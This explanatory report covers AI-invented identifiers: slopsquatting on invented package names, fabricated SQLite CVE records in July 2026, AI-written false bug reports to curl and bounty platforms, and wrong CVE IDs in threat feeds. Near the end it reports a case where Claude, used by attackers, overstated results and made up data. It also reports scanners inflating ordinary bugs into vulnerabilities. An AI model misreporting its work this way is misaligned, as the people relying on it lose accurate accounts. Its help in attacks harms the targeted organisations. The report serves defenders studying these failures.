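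None of these cases clearly includes all three steps. Churilov's npm name comes closest, because a model invented it before somebody published malware under it. But nobody knows whether the attacker got the name from a model or whether anyone installed the package.

Complete attacks may still have happened. A victim may never find out where a package name came from, particularly if an agent chose it and nobody kept the conversation. An attacker also has no reason to explain why they chose the name.

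### Logs of failed lookups

Registries could supply much of the missing evidence. When a package manager requests a name that does not exist, the registry returns a "not found" error and can record the request. A log of these errors would show which missing names people and agents try to install, and how often, whereas Churilov's data show only what models write. The term "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation about such logs in April 2025.

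A registry could use its log of requests for unregistered names to block the most requested ones before an attacker claims them, or to inspect any new package that uses one. Researchers could compare the log with lists of invented names to see how many of those names lead to an installation attempt. They would still have to separate requests caused by invented names from those caused by typing errors or outdated documentation, since the requests look the same.

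The same log would help attackers. It would rank the names by demand, so they would no longer need to question models and guess which names matter. It would also contain internal package names from companies whose package managers query the public registry by mistake, and attackers need such names for dependency confusion.

A registry can avoid most of this risk by keeping the log private and acting on it internally, or by publishing only totals. Sharing names with outside researchers is riskier, as Churilov's accidental upload shows. But secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can search public documentation for commands with unregistered names, as Eriksen did.

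### Is the danger overstated?

About 99% of the invented package names in Churilov's study were still unregistered after six months, and only one registration is known to have contained malware. The best-known demonstrations of the attack used harmless packages. Some of the largest campaigns described as slopsquatting have other explanations that fit at least as well. Attackers may have better options than registering invented names, since copying a company's internal package names or writing an attractive package gives them more control over whom they reach.

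Others argue that agents will increase the danger. Durnas, for example, points to agents that install packages without asking anyone. Copied skills add to the danger because they can repeat one invented name in hundreds of places. Even at a rate of one in 2,300, a million mentions would include about 440 invented names that somebody registers. At one in 57,000, about 18 of those mentions would be names that had hosted known malware.

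These views are compatible. The risk per mention seems small at present, but the total risk depends on how many packages agents install and how many attackers become interested. The registration rate could rise quickly, because registering a name is free and one person could claim dozens of commonly invented names in an afternoon. A low rate in 2026 is therefore good evidence of what attackers were doing that year, but it doesn't reliably predict what they will do once agents make the names worth claiming.

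## Case report: the fabricated SQLite vulnerabilities of July 2026

In July 2026 MITRE, acting as the CNA, published official CVE records for vulnerabilities that SQLite does not have. SQLite is a database engine that runs inside other programs. Voss estimates in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that about a trillion SQLite databases are in use, including some in every phone. Only a CNA can issue a CVE ID, whereas anyone can register a package name. Even so, checking that the CVE IDs existed would not have revealed that any of these records were false.

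The advisories behind the records came from a new GitHub repository, `programmervuln/cveadvisory-`. Berger (2026) examined it for the security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. The account had published 55 advisories about SQLite, libraw (a library for reading raw digital camera images) and ESP32-audioI2S (an audio library for microcontroller boards). JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated.

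### From publication to rejection

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), a copy of one of the official records, shows that MITRE reserved the ID on 7 June, seven weeks before it published the record. Either the request had arrived by then or MITRE had set aside a block of numbers for later use. The repository was still new when the records came out, so the account's owner may have created it to supply the public reference that a CVE record needs.

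MITRE published the first records on 27 July, and other organisations' software copied them within the hour. *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a log kept by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), shows a copy of one of these records at 15:41 UTC. An import program at the Linux company Red Hat opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), 20 minutes later. NVD listed the record at 16:17.

The earliest known refutation came the next day. Red Hat's security team had opened tickets for Fedora, a free Linux distribution the company sponsors. Petr Khartskhaev, who handled the ticket for Fedora's SQLite package, called the report "completely bogus" in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (2026) and closed the ticket at 13:12 UTC, less than five hours after it was opened. He did the same with CVE-2026-51298. About 75 minutes later, CVE-2026-51302 received a severity score of 9.8.

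Shortly after midnight UTC on 29 July, the Dutch log recorded Red Hat's own rating of 10.0, the highest possible, for CVE-2026-51302. The Dutch centre issued a public notice that morning. By the following day, Red Hat had lowered its rating to 7.6.

SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, objected that same day in a post to the project's forum, *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). He wrote that security analysts had been emailing him about fictitious CVEs and that a random sample contained no valid ones. The Linux company SUSE told him that it had run many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Hipp complained that MITRE accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but demands validation before removing one.

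His objection did not immediately stop MITRE from publishing another SQLite record, which appeared on 30 July, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51292* (2026) shows. JFrog dated its analysis the same day.

MITRE rejected the records at 14:34 UTC on 31 July, just under four days after the first ones appeared. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that MITRE seemed to have rejected "the whole lot". If so, the one advisory that contained a real bug probably lost its CVE ID too. In *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, Baba Aissa (2026) credits Hipp's persistence with the rejection, but Hipp credits pressure from others and says MITRE ignores what SQLite's developers tell it.

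### CVE-2026-51302

According to the record for CVE-2026-51302, one function in SQLite 3.41, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg`, frees memory that another, `exprComputeOperands`, then keeps using. This kind of bug, called a use-after-free, can be serious because an attacker who controls what the program puts in the freed memory next may be able to crash the program or take it over.

Berger found that `exprComputeOperands` does not exist in version 3.41.0. SQLite's developers released that version in February 2023 and added the function in mid-2025.

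The other function, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg`, does exist, but it frees no memory. SQLite turns each query into a small program for a virtual machine, which keeps intermediate results in numbered registers. When part of a query has finished with a register, the function puts its number on a list so that another part can reuse the register. The person or AI that wrote the advisory may have guessed from the word "Release" that the function frees memory.

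The record's mistake about `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` matters more than its wrong version number. A reporter could find a real flaw in a 2025 version and mistype the version number, and the flaw would still need fixing. But no version of SQLite can have the flaw the record describes as long as the function only recycles register numbers.

Berger also ran the advisory's proof of concept, a database query that was supposed to trigger the flaw. It finished without a crash.

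### Missing lines and an invented patch

The record for CVE-2026-51296 describes a use-after-free in the function that removes items from JSON data. It places the error at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c`, but that file has only 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0. Berger found the real function about 2,000 lines earlier than claimed and saw nothing wrong with how it handles memory.

Khartskhaev traced the line numbers to the code in SQLite's latest branch, 3.53.4. He found no use-after-free there either, because the function always returns immediately after freeing memory. The labels in the code he posted also suggest that this code inserts items into JSON data, while the record lists the function that removes them as the vulnerable one.

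The advisory's author therefore probably had access to recent SQLite source code, or used a model that did. CVE-2026-51302 and CVE-2026-51297 also attribute the flaws to real functions that are newer than the version named. The advisories combine mostly genuine names and line numbers into false claims, which makes them more convincing than pure invention.

The advisory for CVE-2026-51303 claimed that SQLite had fixed the flaw in version 3.51.3. Berger compared that version with 3.51.2 and found no changes in the file that was supposed to contain the fix. The advisory also depended on links between data structures that Berger could not find in the code.

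An invented patch can make a false advisory harder to expose, because an administrator who upgrades to the "fixed" version can close the ticket without learning that the vulnerability never existed.

### JFrog's tests

JFrog checked six SQLite records in detail, in four ways:

- **Source inspection:** comparing each advisory with the official source code of versions 3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3.
- **Clean build:** compiling the official releases in isolated containers, so that nothing else on the machine could affect the result.
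- **Proof of concept:** running each advisory's queries, unaltered, under AddressSanitizer. This tool reports when a program uses memory it has already freed, which often causes no visible crash.
- **Metadata audit:** comparing the advisories with the product and version data in NVD and GitHub's advisory database.

| Record | Score | False claim about the code | Result of the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
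| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | Function newer than the version named | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Patch that does not exist | Invalid query |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Line numbers that lead to a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Function newer than the version named | Stopped at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Line numbers beyond the end of the file | Stopped at malformed JSON |
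| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Real function with the wrong number of arguments | Ran normally |

The last column is much weaker evidence than the source inspection, which shows that the described sequence of events can't happen. Three of the six PoCs stopped before reaching the code they were supposed to attack, so they would have failed even if the flaw had been real. The other three show only that those particular queries trigger nothing.

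The figure of 54 fabrications out of 55 comes from a broader audit. Berger does not give record-by-record results for it or identify the advisory with the real bug. For libraw and ESP32-audioI2S, the public evidence is therefore mainly JFrog's total and MITRE's rejection. The SQLite evidence is better because Khartskhaev refuted CVE-2026-51298, which is not among JFrog's six, and both Hipp's sample and SUSE's check with Claude supported the same conclusion.

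### Who scored the records

The records show that CISA supplied the severity scores and NVD displayed them. Berger instead writes that NVD flagged the records as critical and that CISA agreed. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* and Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* repeat Berger's account.

The evidence is most direct for CVE-2026-51296. Akaoma's *CVE-2026-51296 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), which mirrors NVD's data, labels the 7.5 score "Secondary", meaning that an organisation other than NIST assigned it, and identifies that organisation only by a long code beginning 134c704f. An older SQLite record published by GCVE shows the same code next to the name CISA-ADP.

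The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that one update added both the 9.8 score and the weakness type, use-after-free. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) lists CISA as the source of the weakness type. The update also included three ratings that CISA uses to decide how urgent a vulnerability is.

Those ratings were "poc" for exploitation, "yes" for whether attackers could automate an attack, and "total" for technical impact. "Poc" means that a proof of concept was public, which was true in the sense that somebody had posted one, but there is no sign that anyone at CISA ran it. On an exposed system, this nonexistent flaw therefore met every condition for the three-day deadline in CISA's June order except exploitation by attackers.

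Red Hat's 10.0 differs from CISA's 9.8 in only one of the eight ratings in the CVSS vector, because Red Hat assumed that an attack could spread beyond SQLite to other parts of the system. Both scores follow from the record's description, in which a remote attacker might run any code. Anyone who believed that description would have chosen a score close to the maximum.

OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) lists another score, 7.5, which is based on a more difficult attack by someone who already has some access. The entry does not name the scorer, so this could be a later score from NIST or a revision by CISA. The flaw received at least four different scores within about five days.

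### What each organisation accepted

Each organisation added something that made the false records look more credible or easier for software to use.

| Organisation | What it added | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, as CNA | An official ID and description | 27 July |
| CISA | Severity score, weakness type and urgency ratings | 28 July |
| Red Hat | Score of 10.0 and a list of affected products | 29 July |
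| NVD | Product name and version in a standard format | 29 July |
| Dutch National Cyber Security Centre | A public notice that announced a fix | 29 July |

The others relied on MITRE's decision. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that assign IDs for other people's code work on the "honor system". They trust the requester to have verified the report, because they often lack the money, software or details to verify it themselves.

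The simplest check would have been to ask SQLite's developers, but Hipp says that MITRE never contacted them. The CNA rules probably did not require MITRE to do so, because a CNA of last resort may skip this step for suppliers outside the CVE Program, and SQLite is not a CNA. A commenter in the thread that Hipp started argues that the rules did require it. Another commenter suggested that SQLite become a CNA, which would give it control over its own CVE IDs, but Hipp replied that this involved too much process.

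MITRE also published very little information that anyone could check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) preserves the original record, which listed the vendor, product and version as "n/a", although the rules require a record to name at least one product. The commenter who cited the rules adds that MITRE does this routinely, and that for years its records contained invented links to vendors' websites. The thread contains no examples to support the claim about links.

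Scanners can't match "n/a" to anything, but NVD helped make the record readable by software. On 29 July it attached the standard product identifier for SQLite 3.41.0 to CVE-2026-51296, and the Dutch log shows the same identifier on CVE-2026-51302 half an hour later. OSV then derived its entry's list of affected versions from that identifier. NVD had not judged whether the flaw existed.

Red Hat's part is the most surprising, because the refutation was already in its own bug tracker. About 11 hours after Khartskhaev closed the tickets for two other records from the same repository, Red Hat's score of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 appeared in the Dutch log, along with a list of 21 affected product entries. The list included Enterprise Linux versions 6 to 10, even though the CVE record named only SQLite 3.41. Apparently, the people who rated the flaw either had not seen Khartskhaev's comments or did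 not connect the records.

### The Dutch notice

News outlets correctly reported that a Dutch government body had repeated the false claim. NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), issued at 08:59 UTC on 29 July, said that the SQLite Consortium had fixed a vulnerability in version 3.41 and that updates were available.

No such updates existed, and the CVE record had not mentioned any. The notice's mention of them may have come from standard wording, since most official notices concern flaws that the maker has fixed. The notice's score, list of weaknesses and reference to Red Hat products all match Red Hat's assessment, which the Dutch centre had received about eight and a half hours earlier.

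The centre withdrew the notice on 3 August, three days after MITRE's rejection. In the corrected version, NCSC-NL (2026) crossed out the original text and explained that a language model had "very probably" hallucinated the vulnerability. The revision log gives the same explanation without "very probably". The machine-readable part of the withdrawn notice still lists SQLite as affected, with a score of 10.0, so a program that reads only those fields would miss the correction.

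### The decline of NVD review

NIST's analysts used to enrich nearly every new record. In February 2024 a surge in submissions led NIST to pause most of this work. The Next Web reports that the backlog had passed 27,000 records by the end of 2025, and that a federal watchdog accused the agency of wasting money on failed attempts to clear it. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and began to prioritise.

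Berger describes the old NVD as a safety net that has since broken, and Truesec also blames job cuts at CISA. Both problems probably weakened the system, but they don't fully explain this case, because NVD did process some of the false records. Akaoma's mirror lists CVE-2026-51296 as "Analyzed" on the evening of 29 July, after Hipp had publicly objected. NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) shows that NVD also listed affected software in that record on 29 July and labelled one of its two links, presumably the one to the fabricated advisory, "Third Party Advisory".

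NIST prioritizes software that the federal government uses, which very likely includes SQLite, so the SQLite records may have qualified for priority treatment. NVD gave them some attention within two days and let them through, because enrichment does not test whether a flaw exists. An analyst with more time might have noticed that the only evidence came from an unknown repository. But a return to full enrichment would not by itself have required anyone to read SQLite's code or run the proof of concept.

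### Copies that outlived the rejection

NVD marked CVE-2026-51302 as rejected within 45 minutes of MITRE's decision. Other databases were slower:

- OSV's entry for CVE-2026-51302 still presented the flaw as real in a version modified on 1 August, 13 hours after the rejection.
- OpenCVE's page for the same record combines the rejection notice with a headline score of 10.0.
- SUSE's data for CVE-2026-51304 still contained the rating "important" on 1 August, although SUSE had told Hipp days earlier that Claude considered many of the records fabricated.
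- CIRCL's summary of Red Hat's data for CVE-2026-51304 on 4 August counts 106 products as not affected, but also one as affected and four as fixed.

Invicti's *Sqlite Use After Free Vulnerability*, an entry in the scanner company's database, rates CVE-2026-51302 as critical and does not mention that the record was rejected. The software company Bitnami had copied the record into its own database on 30 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51303* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that record's 9.8 severity score. Some of these pages may have changed since, but they show why an organisation that imported the records in July can't rely on its suppliers to remove them and should compare its open tickets with the current CVE List.

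The records also created work before anyone corrected them. Red Hat's main ticket for CVE-2026-51296 had eight further tickets attached, including Khartskhaev's. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* now states that, after independent analysis, the company found its products unaffected. No one has published an estimate of the time spent on the case.

### Did a language model write the advisories?

JFrog combined the advisories into one file, which the AI-text detector GPTZero classified as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and advisories follow a fixed pattern that may look AI-generated even when a person writes them. A single result for the combined file also can't show that a model wrote every advisory in it.

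The errors suggest that a language model wrote the advisories. They confidently cite functions that are missing from the named version, a patch that never happened and a function with the wrong arguments, all of which are typical mistakes for language models. A careless person who skimmed the source code could make some of the same mistakes, but would be less likely to produce more than 50 detailed advisories.

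A person may have edited or pieced together a model's output. The official description of CVE-2026-51302 begins "SQLite 3.41 has a use-after-free vulnerability exists in", a grammatical error that current models rarely make. AI authorship is still the most likely explanation for most of the material. Berger is similarly cautious, calling the records possible AI slop in one place and fabricated in another.

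The motive is unknown and can't be determined from the advisories alone. The account's owner may have wanted credit for discovering vulnerabilities, believed a model's findings without checking them, or been testing the CVE system.

### Signs of an invented advisory

Berger lists several warning signs, most of which also appear in some genuine advisories.

| Sign | Example from this case | Why a genuine advisory might show it |
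|---|---|---|
| The software's maker does not mention the flaw | None of the records appeared on SQLite's vulnerability page | The flaw is new, or the project has no such page |
| No link to a code change that fixes the flaw | The links led to a source file and the advisory itself | Nobody has fixed the flaw yet |
| Empty or contradictory product data | Vendor, product and version all "n/a" | The CNA left the fields empty |
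| Code that the named version does not contain | Line 3555 of a file with 2,706 lines | The reporter gave the wrong version |

Empty product data is probably the weakest of these signs. The older SQLite record at GCVE has the same "n/a" entries, so rejecting every such record would discard many genuine ones.

References to missing code are the most useful sign of fabrication, because anyone with the source code can check a function name or line number within minutes. If the code is missing, the next step is to check the latest version, as Khartskhaev did, in case the reporter found a real flaw but named the wrong release. He also noticed that two of the records described the same piece of code, and that SQLite's developers had acknowledged neither.

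A full test, which involves building the software and running a proof of concept, takes much longer than the lookup. Berger told The Next Web that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while verification takes as much as it always did. That is true of a full test, but the lookup would have exposed at least three of JFrog's six records.

Hipp advised users to assume that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake. That advice was reasonable during a flood of false records, but it would be dangerous as a permanent rule. Another participant in the forum thread pointed out that a few CVEs against SQLite have been valid.

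### Agents that read the records

Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix CVE-2026-51302 might search for the missing function, write a patch for it anyway and damage working code. The Next Web calls this the real danger. The worry is reasonable, since agents already open draft fixes for vulnerability alerts. However, no published case shows an agent changing code because of these records.

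In the only documented use of a language model on these records, Claude correctly identified them as fabricated for SUSE. However, SUSE has not published its prompts or an error rate, and it seems to have asked whether the records were sound. An agent instructed to fix a critical vulnerability may be less likely to question whether it exists, because the instructions assume that it does.

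## Reports from maintainers, bounty programmes and analysts

Unlike the SQLite reports, most false vulnerability reports never become CVE records, because the first person who checks them rejects them. That person is usually a software maintainer or an employee of a bounty platform, a company that receives reports for other organisations and handles the rewards. Maintainers and platform employees know how long a bad report takes to disprove and what was wrong with it, but they are a poor source for how common such reports are. They choose which ones to publish, can seldom be sure that a model wrote them, and tend to speak up when the workload is at its worst.

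### Invented flaws in curl

The fullest record comes from curl, a data-transfer program and library used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI-generated reports since January 2024. By then, curl's bounty programme had received 415 reports. Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that 64 of them (15%) were real vulnerabilities and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs.

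Stenberg described two reports from late 2023. One claimed that somebody had leaked the code changes for CVE-2023-38545, a serious flaw that the curl project was about to disclose. The CVE ID was real, but the supposedly leaked changes belonged to older flaws that were already public. The reporter mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so Stenberg could dismiss the report quickly.

The other report described a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. It was well written and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the reported flaw. He then questioned the reporter, who replied with more fabricated claims, and closed the report that afternoon.

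*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a report from May 2025, included much more false evidence: a modified server, an attack program and the trace of a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The name looks like a blend of ngtcp2 and nghttp3, two real libraries that curl can use for HTTP/3, much as models build package names out of real ones. The curl team closed the report as "not applicable", and it appears in Stenberg's public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder, 2025).

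This report probably made Stenberg change the rules. heise online's *cURL maintainer* describes the trigger as a report about a function that does not exist in curl. Stenberg began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent "AI slop", a common term for careless AI output. Willison (2025) quotes him saying that curl had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help".

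### The cost of checking

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI slop and that about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The slop he could identify explains only a small part of the fall in the valid share from 15%, because without it the share would still have been only about 6%. He also complained of "human slop", equally bad reports that the team often suspected were AI-written but could not immediately recognise as such.

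Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could take up all of that time.

Figures from the worst weeks can also be misleading. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, describes one such week, in which curl received twelve submissions through the bounty platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them. But the project was also receiving good reports, including some by email that a count of HackerOne submissions would have missed, and it had a fourth CVE ready for its next release.

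False reports about curl rarely become official records, because curl, unlike SQLite, is a CNA and assigns its own CVE IDs.

### The end of curl's bounty

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* mentions 20 submissions early that year, none of which identified a vulnerability. By late February far fewer reports were arriving, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. However, curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he wondered whether some senders simply hadn't found the new address yet.

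In March, curl went back to HackerOne but still paid no rewards. Reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, but the slop did not return, so the move to GitHub can't have been the main reason it had gone away. Either the lack of rewards discouraged careless reporters or the models had improved, and curl's figures don't show which.

### The change in report quality during 2026

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15 to 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. He asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed a change were probably more likely to reply.

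| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the bounty to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| March to April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Good reports take more work than bad ones, because somebody has to fix the flaw, find out when it first appeared and write an advisory. The maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

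Madison Ficorilli of GitHub described a similar change at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She said the first four months of the year had been full of "AI slop", an endless stream of inaccurate reports. The models had since improved and were producing mostly valid reports, but this had also made the flawed ones harder to identify. Flawed reports could be so convincing, and take so long to check, that a maintainer might find it easier to decide that one "looks valid enough" and fix the reported problem.

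A maintainer who takes that shortcut may change working code to fix a flaw that never existed, which is what Berger feared an AI agent would do with the SQLite records. The project would also count the report as valid, so some of the measured rise in report quality could come from less checking. This is unlikely at curl, where the team still rejects most claimed vulnerabilities.

Ficorilli dates the change slightly later than Stenberg does. GitHub handles reports about many projects, some of which probably still offered rewards that attracted careless reporters. The SQLite fabrications came in July, well after both dates.

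In October, Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Signs that a model wrote a report therefore no longer help curl distinguish false reports from true ones.

### Invented findings and trivial ones

A report can fail to describe a vulnerability without containing anything invented. In early November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for flaws, sent curl a list of 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team Stenberg leads reached these verdicts:

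| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug that does not threaten security | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding got the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Forty of the 45 findings were not vulnerabilities, but at most four described no real problem. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Anyone can check these verdicts, since curl now handles less serious reports in public.

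In May, an earlier scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, and another was an ordinary bug. The other three described real behaviour that curl's documentation already warned programmers about. The model had read the code correctly but wrongly concluded that this behaviour was a vulnerability.

People often count invented and trivial findings together, partly because bounty programmes normally pay only for vulnerabilities. Their main statistic is therefore the share of reports that describe one, and all other reports are grouped together. Invented and trivial reports also both come with a long explanation and an alarming severity level, and a maintainer can't tell them apart until most of the checking is done. A maintainer who has spent an afternoon on a harmless bug may well call that report slop too.

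An invented finding gives a project nothing, but a trivial one can still lead to a fix or clearer documentation. GitHub's *Raising the bar* therefore treats trivial reports separately from those with a significant security risk. The two also need different checks. A quick lookup can expose an invented function, but deciding whether a real bug threatens anybody takes judgement, and maintainers can disagree.

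That judgement also changes over time. curl raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability during 2026, so a report that counted as valid in spring could have been classed as "just a bug" in autumn. The 11% confirmed in November is therefore not directly comparable with the 15 to 16% in April.

### Real flaws that AI found

AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl while slop was at its worst. In August 2025, three months after Stenberg said he had seen no valid AI-assisted report, Google's Big Sleep team sent him one, which became CVE-2025-9086. The researcher Joshua Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes, and Stenberg found few outright false alarms among the rest. How people used AI mattered at least as much as what the models could do. Rogers was an experienced user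 of a specialised tool, whereas many senders of slop had apparently pasted code into a chatbot and forwarded the answer.

In an undated post, Stenberg (2026) counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026, the same number that the bounty programme had produced between 2019 and July 2025. One of them, CVE-2026-92392, could let a malicious server run code on a computer that uploads data to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it in September using OSS Scanner. Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely, but rated the flaw "high" and brought forward the next release to fix it.

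In other software, the flaws that AI finds look more serious than average. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports an analysis by Google's threat intelligence group of vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those that AI had probably discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the probable AI discoveries low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Attackers exploited one of the probable AI discoveries, CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure.

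This is consistent with curl's experience of mostly trivial findings, because people have examined its code for decades and few serious flaws are left. Google's researchers think the difference in severity is largely due to research programmes aiming these tools at sensitive systems. CVE records also have no standard label for AI discovery, and finders may be keener to mention AI when the flaw is impressive.

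### Figures from bounty platforms and CISA

*The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice) reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% described valid, exploitable vulnerabilities, and that share had held steady. The figures imply that valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 in a year, and all other reports from about 20,000 to 35,200. Reviewers therefore had to reject about 15,000 more reports that month than in March 2025, even though average quality had not fallen.

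The rejected reports include real bugs and probably duplicates, so their number is a poor measure of fabrication. HackerOne (2026) also used these figures to announce a new report-validation service, so it had a reason to emphasise the volume.

Bugcrowd, another platform, had a sharper surge that month. It first reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, excluding legitimate reports that researchers had produced in the traditional way. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* described this as a more than fourfold rise in submissions. Queue growth is a different measure, because a queue contains whatever staff have not yet dealt with and can grow much faster than the number of new reports.

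Bugcrowd traced the surge to several kinds of sender. Some were inexperienced researchers who let AI agents write reports and did not check them, and others ran automated systems that submitted near-identical reports in bulk. A third group was security companies that appeared to be training their own AI systems by sending thin reports from multiple accounts and using Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach a model which findings were valid. Rejections would also have helped these companies, so withholding the reward would not have deterred them.

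Other programmes restricted submissions or stopped paying, but not always because of false reports. Node.js' *HackerOne signal requirement* announced that reporters would need a record of valid submissions, with limited access for newcomers, after more than 30 reports arrived between mid-December and mid-January. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April 2026 and blamed low-quality reports. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* says that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, paused because AI was helping people find more flaws and the balance between finding and fixing them had shifted.

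CISA's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time in August 2026. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the responsible branch, said at DEF CON that this was clearly different from a year earlier, but the published account gives no earlier figure. The number of open cases also depends on how quickly staff close them, and it includes real flaws as well as false reports.

### Threat feeds with wrong CVE IDs

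Some companies use AI to publish short alerts about new vulnerabilities and attacks. In the blog post *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, the vulnerability analyst Jericho describes repeated errors in such alerts on Twitter. One account announced a flaw in Apache's web server under a bogus CVE ID. Another gave the wrong ID and named Cisco as the vendor when the flaw was in another company's product. Jericho also criticises the security company Transilience, whose account he says he corrected many times without a reply.

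He calls all of these errors hallucinated CVE IDs, a label that may cover both IDs that don't exist and real IDs attached to the wrong flaw. He publishes only the errors he noticed, so they don't establish an error rate for any feed. He doesn't know whether defenders acted on the alerts, and suspects nobody may be reading them, since others hardly ever pointed out the mistakes.

### Fabricated findings in a live attack

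Attackers' own AI agents also fabricate findings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude did most of the work with little supervision, but it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to verify its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

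Anthropic was well placed to notice these errors because it could observe how the attackers used its model. But it published no transcripts or indicators of compromise that outsiders could use to check its account, and "often" and "sometimes" don't give a rate. The case confirms that a model's inventions can reach people making decisions during a real operation. It also shows that some false claims take longer to detect than others. An attacker can test a password in seconds by trying to log in, but may need hours to find out that a supposedly secret document is already public.

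### False exploits for a real flaw

In December 2025 a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, led to many proofs of concept that did not demonstrate it. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182 or React2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered it, warned that many of the supposed exploits, unlike the real flaw, required a website's developer to have deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions, such as one that runs system commands.

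False exploits of this kind cause the opposite problem from the SQLite records. A company that tries one on its own server will see the attack fail and may conclude that it doesn't need the patch. A detection rule based on the false exploit may also miss the real attack. Checking the CVE record won't reveal that the exploit is false, because the ID is genuine and its description is correct.

Davidson's explanation shows that these exploits were invalid, but it is less certain how many came from language models. A model asked for an exploit soon after a disclosure could easily produce such code, but so could a person who misunderstood the flaw.

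### The Chinese ship

A more alarming case from September 2026 has much weaker public support. Paganini (2026), in *AI Hallucination Nearly Triggered a US-China Military Confrontation*, reports that an AI-generated intelligence report falsely identified weapons on a Chinese ship and nearly set off a US military operation. This second-hand account on a security news site shows that the allegation exists, but it is not enough to confirm how close the operation came or how much the decision depended on the AI's report.

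Even if the account is accurate, "hallucination" could describe two errors. The model may have invented the weapons, or it may have misread a real photograph or cargo list. Checking that the ship existed would have caught neither error, and an analyst would have had to compare the claim about its cargo with the original evidence.

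## Tests of methods that prevent or catch invented identifiers

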